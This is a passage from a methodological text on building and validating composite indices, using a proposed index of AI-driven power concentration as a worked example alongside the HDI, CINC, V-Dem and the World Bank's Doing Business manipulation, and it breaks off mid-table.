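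*Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) compared these sources of error in the Human Development Index for 99 countries from 1990 to 2006. The United Nations Development Programme classed countries as low (below 0.5), medium or high (0.8 and above), and other organisations acted on the labels. For example, the drug company Merck offered discounts of up to 90 percent to countries in the low category and 75 percent to those in the medium one.

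To isolate data errors, they recalculated each year's scores using that year's formula and the later revised data. The typical gap between the published and recalculated scores was 0.026, ranging from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. To isolate the builder's choices, they kept the revised data fixed and switched between the three formulas the Programme had used, which produced a typical gap of 0.072. Formula changes accounted for 86 percent of the combined variance and data revisions for 14 percent.

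Data revisions put an estimated 11 percent of countries in the wrong category, and formula changes 21 percent. The Programme also kept its cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.8 while the formula changes shifted the scores. Cut-offs that matched the original 1990 judgement would have been 0.55 and 0.70, and would have given 34 percent of countries a different label. These percentages can't be added together because a country can be in more than one group. Ranks were even less reliable. A country's simulated rank differed from its published rank by nine places on average, and the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 21 places in one direction to 20 in the other.

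The 21 percent is open to challenge because the Programme changed its formula to improve it, so anyone who thinks the latest formula is right has no reason to count the older ones as error. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the figure can also be read as how far today's scores might move if the Programme keeps revising its formula, as it did again in 2010. The split between 86 and 14 percent probably wouldn't hold for an AI index, since much of the data would come from companies that choose what to disclose.

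### Recomputing the index

Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola set out the standard way to measure this kind of uncertainty in 2005, and the OECD handbook, which they helped to write, follows it. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the index under all defensible choices to see how widely the results spread. Sensitivity analysis then works out which choices cause the spread. The steps are:

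1. List the defensible options for each choice, such as two goalposts, three sets of weights, or leaving out one indicator. For an uncertain raw figure, list a range of possible values.
2. Give each option a probability.
3. Draw one option for every choice at random, and calculate the index with that combination.
4. Repeat this, usually thousands of times.
5. Report the spread of the results.
6. Divide the variance of the results among the choices.

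The random draws save work because ten choices with three options each make 59,049 combinations. The worked example needs no draws if the builder considers only two choices with two options each: an upper goalpost for political spending of $200 million or $400 million, and an arithmetic or geometric mean. The table shows how much the index rises from 2024 to 2026 for each of the four combinations.

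| Upper goalpost for spending | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| $400 million | 0.167 | 0.193 |

The index rises in all four cases because all three indicators moved towards the companies, so the direction of the change is secure. With the arithmetic mean and the $200 million goalpost, the rise would be between 0.05 (all the weight on labour's share) and 0.50 (all of it on political spending), whatever the weights. The size of the rise is much less certain, since the smallest figure in the table is a third below the largest.

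### Which choice causes the spread

The usual way to divide the variance is with Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of a choice $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(Y \mid X_i)\big)}{V(Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the result, here the rise in the index. This is the correlation ratio from the section on weights, with a choice by the builder in place of an indicator. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the builder settled that choice.

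The average rise is 0.246 with the lower goalpost and 0.180 with the higher one. The variance of those two averages is 0.00111 and the variance of all four results is 0.00120, so the choice of goalpost explains about 92 percent of the variance. The average rise is 0.208 with one type of mean and 0.218 with the other, so by the same calculation the choice of mean explains about 2 percent.

The remaining 6 percent is an interaction, which arises when the effect of one choice depends on another. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the rise by 0.007 with the $200 million goalpost but raises it by 0.026 with the $400 million one. The total Sobol' index includes a choice's interactions:

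$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big(V(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big)}{V(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except $X_i$. The index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, once the builder has fixed all the other choices. It is 98 percent for the goalpost and 8 percent for the type of mean. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction.

To narrow the range, a builder should start with the choice that has the highest first-order index. For a choice with a total index near zero, any option will do. In this example, the builder should focus on the goalpost and can put off choosing a mean until working with a country whose scores are more lopsided.

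The shares of variance depend on the list of options as well as on the index. If the two goalposts were $200 million and $210 million, the goalpost would explain only about half of the variance, and the rise would be between 0.239 and 0.250. A builder could make any index look robust by listing alternatives that are nearly the same. Leaving out an option that would widen the range has a similar effect. For example, the logarithmic scale from the section on normalisation would give a rise of 0.16, just below the range in the table. Builders should publish the list, with reasons, before they run the analysis.

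### The test of the Technology Achievement Index

The OECD handbook applies the method to the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. The first analysis covered 23 countries and varied five choices: the normalisation method, which indicator, if any, to leave out, the aggregation rule, the weighting method, and which of 20 experts supplied the weights. The three aggregation rules were a weighted sum, a geometric mean and a Condorcet-type count of wins. The second analysis covered 72 countries, used only the weighted sum, and also varied the method of filling gaps in the data. The table gives the Sobol' indices for the average distance between countries' simulated and published ranks.

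| Choice | First-order, any aggregation rule | Total, any aggregation rule | First-order, weighted sum only | Total, weighted sum only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 25% | 43% | fixed | fixed |
| Leaving out an indicator | 15% | 44% | 14% | 21% |
| Choice of expert | 7% | 40% | 20% | 59% |
| Weighting method | 4% | 33% | 21% | 62% |
| Normalisation | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Filling gaps | not varied | not varied | 0% | under 1% |

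In the first analysis, countries moved almost three places on average, and some combinations that counted wins moved them by nine. The handbook concludes that the index would be "not a robust measure" if the options reflected real disagreement among experts. The rankings changed much less in the second analysis. Index builders therefore have to agree on an aggregation rule early, and a good place to start is the previous section's question about how much harm one extreme dimension does.

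The first-order indices add up to only about half of the variance, so looking at one choice at a time would have missed the rest. The Netherlands ranked anywhere from about sixth, using the geometric mean and weights from budget allocation, to about sixteenth, using the count of wins and weights from paired comparisons.

Normalisation had almost no effect in the handbook's test, although the goalpost dominated the worked example, mainly because the two measure different things. The handbook's test concerned countries' ranks, and large changes in the weights masked any effect of rescaling. The worked example measures the size of a change in one country, which moving a goalpost directly stretches or shrinks. An AI index that tracks change therefore can't rely on the handbook's finding that normalisation hardly matters.

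### Margins of error and the people who ignore them

Some publishers already report uncertainty every year. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate over 200 economies on six dimensions, such as rule of law and control of corruption, using 35 sources of expert and public opinion. The current method, which Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, treats each source as a noisy reading of the same underlying quality, gives more weight to more precise sources, and calculates a standard error for every score. The score plus or minus 1.64 standard errors is a 90 percent confidence interval.

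In 2024, just over 60 percent of all pairs of countries had clearly different scores. For nearly four pairs in ten, a table of ranks would show an order that the data can't support. Changes over time are even harder to establish. Between 2004 and 2024, 65 percent of economies improved their score for government effectiveness, ignoring margins of error. Across the six dimensions, only about 7 percent improved by more than the margins of error, and about 6 percent declined by more than the margins.

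Jiang and colleagues count a change only if the two years' intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. If both scores have a standard error of $s$, the intervals separate when the scores are about $3.3s$ apart. A direct test of the difference between two independent scores, at the same 90 percent level, requires a gap of only $2.3s$. Some real changes therefore count as no change, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between 7 percent and 65 percent.

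The World Bank's method also repeats a source's last figure in years when the source publishes nothing. Without this, the standard errors for 2024 would be 3 to 8 percent larger. Repeating old figures is reasonable for opinions about governance, which change slowly, but not for new AI computing capacity, which doubles about every nine months, so last year's figure would be about 60 percent too low.

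The method treats disagreement between sources as a sign of error, which works because the sources are reflective indicators. Most indicators of power are formative, so in an AI index the gaps between them don't measure error. The builder has to estimate each indicator's error separately and carry it through the calculation. Margins based on disagreement also miss any mistake that all the sources share, such as a common bias among the experts who score democracies.

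Many users of World Bank governance scores leave out the margins of error anyway. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a study of what states may do about false information, compares countries' rule of law scores as if each were exact. The median is −0.38 for countries whose laws include the power to require corrections and 0.05 for the others. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates how 135 countries govern AI, rescales the same scores to 0–100 and uses them as an indicator without their margins of error.

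Ignoring the margins of error probably does little damage in these two cases. Random errors mostly cancel out in a comparison of large groups. In the Global Index, rule of law has about 3 percent of the weight, so an error of five points in that score would move the total by only about 0.15 points. Ignoring the margins does more harm when a journalist reports that one country has overtaken its neighbour, or when a country's score crosses a cut-off.

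### An audit of an AI index

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also offers the best current example of a robustness check on an AI index. Its statistical "pre-audit" used an adapted version of a tool from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to calculate the ranking in 48 ways. Combining seven methods of normalisation, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean gave 42 of these. Four more used countries' ranks on each indicator directly, one counted wins between pairs of countries, and one used the data without filled gaps for comparison.

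The geometric mean changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights. This was true even though the audit used a softened version, which adds 50 to each score before taking the mean and subtracts 50 afterwards. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary geometric mean is 30, but the softened version gives 42, closer to the arithmetic mean of 50. Many countries score zero on several indicators because they have few AI policies, and the geometric mean penalises them heavily.

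The estimates used to fill in missing data mattered for a few places. Palestine lacked data on eight indicators and moved by ten or more ranks when zeros replaced the estimates. Leaving out any single indicator had little effect. Dropping the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined 34 ranks, or about a quarter of a rank on average.

Adeleke and colleagues publish an interval of ranks for every country. Norway stays first and South Sudan last throughout. China ranks 42nd, with an interval of 40 to 72, and South Africa ranks 77th, with an interval of 48 to 79. Both official ranks are near one end of the interval, so the developers' choices placed China higher, and South Africa lower, than most of the alternatives would have.

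These intervals are narrower than the full range of results. They come from 15 versions of the index that all use the arithmetic mean and linear normalisation, with each country's highest and lowest ranks dropped. They therefore leave out the choice that changed the ranking most. The developers argue that this keeps the intervals consistent with the index's own method, and the handbook similarly fixed the aggregation rule in its second test. This approach is reasonable if the developers had a reason to use the arithmetic mean before they saw the results. Otherwise, the intervals omit the choice readers most need to know about. Even among the linear versions, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

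The 48 versions also test only the builders' choices, so the intervals leave out errors in the survey answers and borrowed scores. Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent, but they don't name the auditor, and one of them co-wrote the user guide to the original tool. But they have published their data and scoring code, so outsiders can repeat the work.

Most indices still offer far less than this. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, the misinformation study, scores state powers by severity and tried only one alternative, in which every power counts equally. It reports the same regional pattern under both, with the Asia-Pacific and African groups highest and the Western group lowest. But regional averages can stay in order while individual states swap places. A law that only allows imprisonment scores 5 in the main version, and one that allows both corrections and the removal of content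 scores 3. With equal weights, they score 1 and 2. The authors acknowledge that other weights may affect individual jurisdictions, but they don't show which ones or by how much.

### Reporting without false precision

False precision means reporting a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. The worked example gives 0.58 for 2026, but the four versions give values from 0.45 to 0.58, so the second decimal place is meaningless as a measure of the level. According to its *Short Methodology Note*, Transparency International sensibly rounds its Corruption Perceptions Index scores, which run from 0 to 100, to whole numbers and publishes a standard error and confidence interval with each. Builders should still keep the unrounded figures in the data file, because changes calculated from rounded scores would contain rounding errors.

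Publishing two intervals for an AI index, one for errors in the data and one for the builder's choices, would help readers see whether the uncertainty is likely to shrink as the data improve.

Bands are better than ranks when many scores are close together, but a score near the edge of a band could easily belong in the next one. In the study by Wolff and colleagues, Brazil's score of 0.79 put it in the medium category. After they allowed for data revisions and formula changes, it had a 54 percent chance of being medium and a 46 percent chance of being high. Readers would have learned much more from those probabilities than from the label.

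An index that tracks change should also come with the probability that it rose. Suppose the worked example goes from 0.58 in 2026 to 0.60 in 2027, and data errors give each score a standard error of 0.03. If the errors in the two years are independent and follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.042$$

and the probability that the index really rose is about 68 percent. Many errors persist from year to year, however, as when a company always leaves the same spending out of its reports. If the errors in the two years have a correlation of 0.9, most of them cancel in the subtraction. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.013, and the probability rises to about 93 percent. The same two published scores can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence of a rise, and readers can't tell which unless the builder reports on the change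 as well as the levels.

If an index rises in 90 of 100 recomputed versions, the probability that it rose is 90 percent only for someone who considers all the versions equally plausible. Adding ten near-copies of one version would also change the figure. It is safer to report the number of versions and describe the ones that disagree.

A fair summary of the worked example would be that the index rose between 2024 and 2026 in every version tested, by 0.17 to 0.25, and that the size of the rise depends mainly on the upper goalpost for political spending. This is short enough for a press release, and the first half is still accurate if a journalist quotes it alone.

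## Testing whether the index measures what it claims

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept and not something else. All four versions of the worked example rise between 2024 and 2026, but they use the same three indicators (computing capacity, labour's share and political spending). If these are a poor guide to power, every version has the same error, and recalculating the index won't reveal it.

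Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "democracy", from a systematised concept, which is the particular definition a researcher adopts. They would test a measure only against the systematised concept. People confuse the two when they argue about a measure. Someone who thinks Dahl's definition of power is too narrow is disputing the concept, while someone who accepts the definition but doubts that owning chips changes what anybody else does is disputing the measurement. An index can fit one definition well and another badly, so nobody can judge whether it is valid until its builder has chosen a definition.

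Researchers have several ways to test a measure, and Adcock and Collier treat each as one kind of evidence, insufficient by itself.

| Test | What the builder checks | What passing shows | How a bad index could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The indicators include every part of the definition and nothing foreign to it | The index could measure the construct | The data behind an indicator are wrong |
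| Agreement | The index moves with other measures of the same construct | The measures probably have something in common | They share a mistake |
| Independence | The index doesn't simply follow something else, such as national wealth | It isn't an old measure under a new name | Random numbers also pass |
| Prediction | The index forecasts what the construct should cause | It is useful for that outcome | Something else causes both |
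| Known cases | Well-understood cases get sensible scores | There are no gross errors | The builder adjusted the index to fit those cases |

### What the tests catch

An index's indicators can leave out part of the concept it defines. Pamela Paxton found, as Adcock and Collier describe, that several scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but counted only men's right to vote. Her corrected measure gave substantially different findings. Indicators can also measure something outside the concept. Tatu Vanhanen measured political competition partly by the percentage of votes won by parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measured the structure of the party system. The worked example has the first fault, because its title would describe a shift of power away from citizens, but none of its indicators shows whether citizens can still get a decision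 reversed.

Agreement with existing measures is the easiest test to run, and builders often report it as a correlation. But if a builder claims that a new index captures a side of power that older indices miss, a correlation of 0.98 with one of them means the new index has probably captured nothing new.

An obvious check is whether the index mostly tracks national wealth, since rich countries own more chips, attract more AI companies and have more money to spend on politics. If an index of AI power had a correlation of 0.95 with income per head, income would account for about 90 percent of its variance (0.95 squared), leaving about 10 percent for anything specific to AI. The exposure scores that turned out to track cognitive work had the same weakness. The builder should then compare countries of similar income and see whether the differences in their scores make sense.

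To validate an index by prediction, a researcher usually takes a well-established causal claim as given and checks whether the index reproduces it. Zachary Elkins did this with the claim that democracies rarely fight one another. A graded measure of democracy strongly supported the claim, while a yes-or-no measure gave no statistically significant support, even though the two kinds of measure correlate strongly. Strongly correlated measures can therefore give different results when used to test a claim. A researcher who validates an index this way can't then use it to test the same claim, because that would be circular.

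An index can be checked against known cases without statistics. Guillermo O'Donnell rejected judging a democracy's security by its ability to survive severe crises, because some Latin American democracies would then rank above those of southern Europe. Tellis (2000) notes in the RAND study *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* that some aggregate indicators of national power classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers. But an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in early 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

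### The Composite Index of National Capability

Political scientists have tested few indices of power as thoroughly as the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced it in 1972 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on conflicts since 1816. It averages a country's shares of six world totals:

$$CINC_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} r_{k,i}$$

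Here $r_{k,i}$ is country $i$'s share of world total $k$. The six totals are population, urban population, iron and steel production, primary energy consumption, military expenditure and military personnel. They are weighted equally, so people, industry and armed forces each carry a third of the weight. A hypothetical country with 18 percent of the world's people, 20 percent of its city dwellers, 50 percent of its steel production, 26 percent of its energy use, and 12 percent each of its military spending and personnel would score 0.23. Without steel, it would score about 0.18.

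Steel production was a reasonable proxy in 1940 for the ability to fight a long war, but it is a worse one today. CINC also has no indicator for the quality of weapons or the productivity of workers. It has ranked China above the United States since the mid-1990s, when the American military budget was many times larger and American technology was far ahead.

Researchers also use CINC to measure how quickly power shifts, which is what an AI index would be for. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014) calculates the movement of power between countries from one year to the next as

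$$MOVE = \frac{\sum_i |s_i^{t-1} - s_i^{t}|}{2\,(1 - s_m^{t})}$$

where $s_i^t$ is country $i$'s share of capabilities in year $t$ and $s_m^t$ is the smallest share. If three countries go from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 45, 35 and 20 percent, the result is 0.10 divided by 1.6, or about 0.06. The paper then averages this over five years. Any flaw in the shares passes straight into the measure of change. A country whose share of world steel fell from 12 to 6 percent would lose 0.01 on CINC, and so appear to lose power, even if it had put the money into chip factories.

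*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested CINC on militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force against each other. Researchers usually turn the index into a capability ratio, for example by dividing one side's score by the sum of the two, so scores of 0.06 and 0.02 give the stronger side 0.75. The paper found that this ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes ended.

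Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build another measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. Their algorithms treat each of CINC's components as a separate predictor and find the combination that best fits past outcomes. The score gives a set of probabilities for a pair of countries, including the probability that A wins if A and B fight. Carroll and Kenkel report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the CINC ratio. They also put it into 18 earlier analyses that had used the standard measure as a control, and it usually improved the fit, both on the data used for estimation and on data held back.

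Since the data were the same, most of the fault lay in the fixed formula, which discarded information that the six components contained. But ten times a very small improvement over guessing may still be modest. Even a perfect measure of military strength would predict disputes imperfectly, because their outcomes also depend on how much each side cares and who its allies are, and because countries rarely start disputes they are sure to lose. The learned score is also valid for a narrower purpose, estimating who would win a dispute, and nobody has shown that it measures influence over trade rules or technical standards.

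*The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, reports that CINC and alternative measures all correlate strongly with one another, and concludes that the choice between them is unlikely to make a massive difference. Carroll and Kenkel's result is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Correlations across all countries mostly reflect size, and any sensible measure puts the United States above Luxembourg. Measures can disagree about countries of similar strength, which are harder to compare, without much effect on the overall correlation.

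The same chapter shows why it is hard to validate CINC through theory. Theorists disagree about whether equal power keeps the peace or invites war. In the chapter's data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, a country is more likely to start a confrontation the stronger it is relative to its opponent, which favours the view that equal power keeps the peace. When the analysis ignores who started it, unequal pairs fight less often, which favours the opposite view. The textbook presents this as a contradiction and offers no explanation, but both findings could be true. If each of two equal countries has a 4 percent chance of starting a fight, while in an unequal pair the stronger has a 3 percent chance and the weaker 1 percent, the stronger side starts more fights than the weaker, but the unequal pair fights half as often as the equal pair.

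The effect is also small. In the first analysis, doubling a country's power relative to its opponent's raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6 percent, while being neighbours multiplies them by about 23. The theory is too unsettled to show whether CINC is a good measure. Theories about how AI changes power are newer and less tested, so they can't be used to validate an AI index either.

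### Subtracting the costs

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that CINC and gross domestic product (GDP) share a deeper fault, because both count a country's gross resources. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it, and can use only what is left over against other countries.

A country with a billion people who each produce $1,000 a year has a GDP of $1 trillion, while one with 50 million people who each produce $10,000 has a GDP of $500 billion. If keeping a person alive costs $800 a year, the first has $200 billion left and the second $460 billion. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure of this kind, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. Beckley used a simpler stand-in, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which makes the second country five times as powerful as the first.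 He found that it predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than gross measures did. It also fits the First Opium War, which China lost to Britain in 1842 despite having the larger economy.

The argument applies to indicator A in the worked example, the top owners' share of computing capacity. If two companies each own a million AI chips, and one has rented out 900,000 under long contracts and the other 300,000, the first has 100,000 left for its own models and the second has 700,000. Whether to subtract the rented chips depends on the definition of power. Rented chips do little for the owner's research, but customers who can't find another supplier may have to accept the owner's terms, so the gross figure could be the better measure of power over customers. CINC's builders didn't specify whom the power was over, so they never had to face this question.

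### The dispute over democratic decline

CINC is made of counts, and its critics say it counted the wrong things. Many measures of democracy rely on expert judgement, which critics worry is unreliable. The largest is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks several experts per country to score narrow questions, such as how free the press is from government censorship, and uses a statistical model to combine their answers, allowing for some experts being stricter than others. V-Dem's scores show democracy declining worldwide over roughly the past decade.

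Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that objective indicators show little of the global decline in democracy that appears in expert ratings. These indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much they win, need less judgement to record. Experts may have become harsher as news about threats to democracy has multiplied, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that election results don't reveal. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but they thought existing evidence did not justify claiming a major global decline.

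V-Dem's researchers replied in the same journal that the objective indicators cover only part of democracy. A government can take over the courts and the public broadcaster and still win elections by its usual margin. Recording the supposedly objective facts also takes judgement, such as deciding whether an opposition party was really free to compete. The researchers also tested whether experts had become stricter over time and found little sign of it.

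In terms of the table above, Little and Meng showed a failure of agreement, and V-Dem replied that the other measures fail on coverage. This is a strong reply, because an indicator can stay flat while the thing it measures gets worse. A government may jail fewer journalists because it has already frightened them into silence. But coverage alone can't validate V-Dem's trend, since even a questionnaire that covers everything depends on how experts answer it. The decline in particular countries, where experts can point to specific laws and arrests, seems much better established than the size of the fall in the global average. A small shift in the experts' standards across many countries would distort that average most.

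Experts can also be biased in ways that don't change over time. Adcock and Collier cite work by Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton, who used a statistical model to split the variance in eight indicators of democracy, drawn from three sources, into valid measurement, systematic bias and random error. They found that Raymond Gastil's ratings were too high for Catholic countries and traditional monarchies and too low for Marxist-Leninist states. Such a bias distorts comparisons between countries, but it mostly cancels out in one country's trend.

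### What this means for expert ratings of AI power

The AI Power Disparity Index would use a panel to choose its indicators, and any index that covers informal influence will probably need expert scores as well. Those scores are more likely to drift than V-Dem's because news coverage of AI has grown enormously since 2022. A panellist who reads every week about the power of AI companies may score a company higher in 2026 than in 2024 even if its power has not changed.

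V-Dem uses short descriptions of imaginary countries, called anchoring vignettes, to compare how strict its experts are. An AI index could reuse the same imaginary cases every year. Suppose a panel scores a fictional company's influence over a fictional government at 0.50 in 2024 and 0.60 in 2026. Because the description is the same, the rise reflects a change in the panel's standards. If the same panel's score for a real company rose from 0.55 to 0.70, about 0.10 of that rise is drift and the other 0.05 may be real change. This assumes that panellists judge fictional and real companies alike, but they may not, because they read news only about the real one.

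The builder can also keep some panellists from year to year and compare their scores with those of newcomers. Having a new panel rate 2024 again in 2026 is less useful, because the panellists would know what happened after 2024. To look for lasting biases, the builder could check whether famous companies, or companies from a rival country, get higher scores than others with the same record of winning contracts and changing laws.

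Each expert score should be paired with a count-based measure that is expected to move in the same direction, and the measure should be chosen before anyone sees the data. For a company's influence over a legislature, it might be the fraction of the company's requested amendments that become law. If the score rises and the measure doesn't, the builder should find out which amendments the experts had in mind. The measure may not capture influence gained in private meetings, or the experts may be reacting to headlines.

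Carroll and Kenkel's approach is harder to copy because they learned their formula from the outcomes of two centuries of disputes. An AI index might eventually have data on a few hundred bills that AI companies lobbied on. That could support a learned score for influence over legislation, but it wouldn't help measure power over workers or culture.

### Separating AI from other causes

Even if an index passes all of these tests and does measure a shift of power, its title may still be too strong. "AI-driven" is a claim about cause, and much else has changed since 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and the United States held a presidential election in 2024 and raised tariffs sharply in 2025.

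The simplest check is to compute the index for earlier years. In the worked example, labour's share falls by half a percentage point a year between 2024 and 2026. If it had also fallen by half a point a year from 2012 to 2022, there would be no faster decline to attribute to AI. If it had fallen by only 0.2 points a year, AI would be one possible explanation for the extra 0.3 points. Part of the payroll gap for young workers also predates ChatGPT, which is why critics dispute its cause.

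The other two indicators would pass this check automatically. Political spending by AI companies was close to zero before 2022 because there were few AI companies, so any index that includes it will look flat and then rise sharply. The builder should replace such indicators with ones that could have changed before 2022, such as the five largest technology companies' share of all political spending or the five largest owners' share of all data-centre capacity. If those shares were already rising steadily, AI may have continued a shift that cloud computing began.

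A long series also allows comparison with placebo dates, when no AI arrived. The American labour share series starts in 1947, so it has 37 separate two-year periods before the end of 2022. If the share fell by at least one point in eight of them, a one-point fall between 2024 and 2026 matches what happened more than a fifth of the time without generative AI. If it fell that much in none of them, the recent fall is unusual, although something else new could still have caused it.

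Placebo groups deal with causes that arrived at the same time as AI. These are groups that AI should barely touch but the rival cause should. The estimate is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the placebo group:

$$\hat{\tau} = (Y_{E,after} - Y_{E,before}) - (Y_{P,after} - Y_{P,before})$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $E$ the exposed group and $P$ the placebo group. Suppose hiring in exposed office jobs drops from 100 to 85 after 2022. Hiring in the building trades, which is sensitive to interest rates but hardly affected by AI, drops from 100 to 90, so the estimated effect of AI is −5. Hiring of nurses, which depends little on interest rates, rises from 100 to 103, so using nurses as the placebo group gives an estimate of −18. The building trades are the better comparison if interest rates are the main rival explanation, but an index developer who wanted a dramatic result could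 pick the nurses. Workers who leave exposed jobs may also move into the placebo group, which would make AI's effect look larger.

Political spending can have a placebo too, such as spending by drug and oil companies. If their spending rose by half because of the election while AI companies' spending tripled from $50 million to $150 million, the election would explain about $25 million of the AI companies' extra $100 million. That $25 million accounts for 0.04 points of the total 0.25-point rise in the worked example.

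Testing many dates and groups gives a builder many chances to find a flattering answer, so the builder should publish the tests before the data arrive, along with the results that would count against the index. Useful commitments are specific enough to fail:

- If by 2029 labour's share has fallen no faster in industries that adopted AI early than in similar ones that adopted it late, the title will no longer include "AI-driven".
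- If a regulator makes the largest owner of computing capacity sell half of it to small firms, and the concentration score doesn't fall within a year, the builder will replace that indicator.
- If panel scores rise as much for the fictional companies as for the real ones, the index will leave them out.

Other causes can also combine with AI. High interest rates may push a firm to cut costs, and AI may let it do so by cutting staff. No calculation can neatly divide the lost jobs between the two causes, because neither would have been enough alone. An index that measures shifts in power, with separate estimates of AI's contribution under different comparisons, would be easier to defend than a single figure that mixes the size of the shift with AI's share of it.

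### When there is no case to predict

Placebo tests and dispute records work because they draw on many cases. Extreme concentration of power, in Stead and Hobbs's sense of irreversibly disempowering most people, has no clear precedent on a global scale. If an index indicated that this was coming, people might be unable to tell for decades whether it was right.

If one index implies a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extreme concentration and another implies 1 percent, the probability of ten years without it is about 99 percent under the first and 90 percent under the second. The ratio between those probabilities is only 1.1, so a decade without the event gives almost no reason to prefer either index. If extreme concentration did happen, most people would by definition no longer be able to act on the evidence.

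Researchers could test the index on smaller, more common shifts in power. They could score historical cases such as the East India Company's rule in Bengal, company towns and military coups, and check whether the score rose before people lost the ability to resist. The index would need indicators that exist for those cases, which rules out any based on computer chips. The cases are also an imperfect comparison because rulers still needed soldiers and workers, and the main argument for worrying about AI is that this need could disappear.

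Builders can also test intermediate steps within a few years. If high scores go with concentration, companies with high scores should win more of the regulatory fights they enter, and governments should reverse fewer decisions that favour them. Finding these patterns would support the index only over the range of scores seen so far. A relationship that holds between 0.2 and 0.6 may break down at 0.9, for instance if governments nationalise any company that gets too strong.

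The only way left to test the top of the scale is to apply the formula to imaginary situations, which requires no future data. The builder writes descriptions of, say, twenty possible societies, from ordinary competition to rule by one company with an AI-run police force. People who haven't seen the formula rank them by how much power ordinary citizens have left, and the builder compares their ranking with the index's. Under the worked example's formula, a society where one company had 90 percent of computing capacity and ran the police could easily score below the invented country of 2026 if wages were high and the company spent nothing on politics.

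## Gaming, data control and use in policy

Every test in the previous section assumes that nobody is trying to change the result, which is no longer a safe assumption once money or reputation depends on an index. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually shorten it to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

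An indicator is useful because it normally moves with something harder to measure. The number of staff who open an AI tool each day is a fair guide to a firm's AI adoption, as long as they open it only to get work done. If managers publish a league table of use, some staff will run pointless queries to rank higher. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) mentions Amazon workers who gamed an internal AI leaderboard.

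People can change an index without changing what it is meant to measure by moving an indicator alone, by misreporting data, or by pressing the people who calculate it. The worked example, which scored 0.58 for 2026, is open to all of these:

- One of the five largest owners of computing capacity, with 14.4 percent of the total, sells its data centres to a dozen small investment funds and rents them all back. If the next-largest owner has 5 percent, the top five's share drops from 72 to 62.6 percent and the index drops to 0.53. The company controls the same chips as before, and nobody has lied.
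- AI companies leave $50 million that they paid to trade associations out of their reported political spending. The index drops to 0.49.
- A company that supplies data threatens to stop unless the builder raises the upper goalpost for political spending to $400 million. The index drops to 0.45.

A better definition of control would deal with the sale and rental, and an audit might find the missing payments, but neither would help a researcher whose supplier is threatening to leave.

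### How staff altered the Doing Business index

The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. According to the internal audit in the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), the 2019 ranking covered 190 countries and used 41 indicators on ten topics, built from about 490,000 data points. Much of the data came from questionnaires the Bank sent to respondents in each country. China's figures covered only Beijing and Shanghai, so the government could have raised its score by simplifying paperwork in those two cities.

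In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team told managers about irregular data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank paused the report, reviewed the data, and in January 2021 hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them, and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

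China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials repeatedly complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other leaders that the ranking ignored their reforms. The Bank was then asking its member countries for more capital and needed China's support. In October 2017 the draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. Its score had gone up, but countries ranked near it had improved more. Over the following week the Bank's staff considered several ways to change the result.

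| Option | China's rank | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the figures as calculated | 85 | The team had already sent this version to the printer |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, rejected it for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Higher than 85 | Staff dropped it because other countries would rise too |
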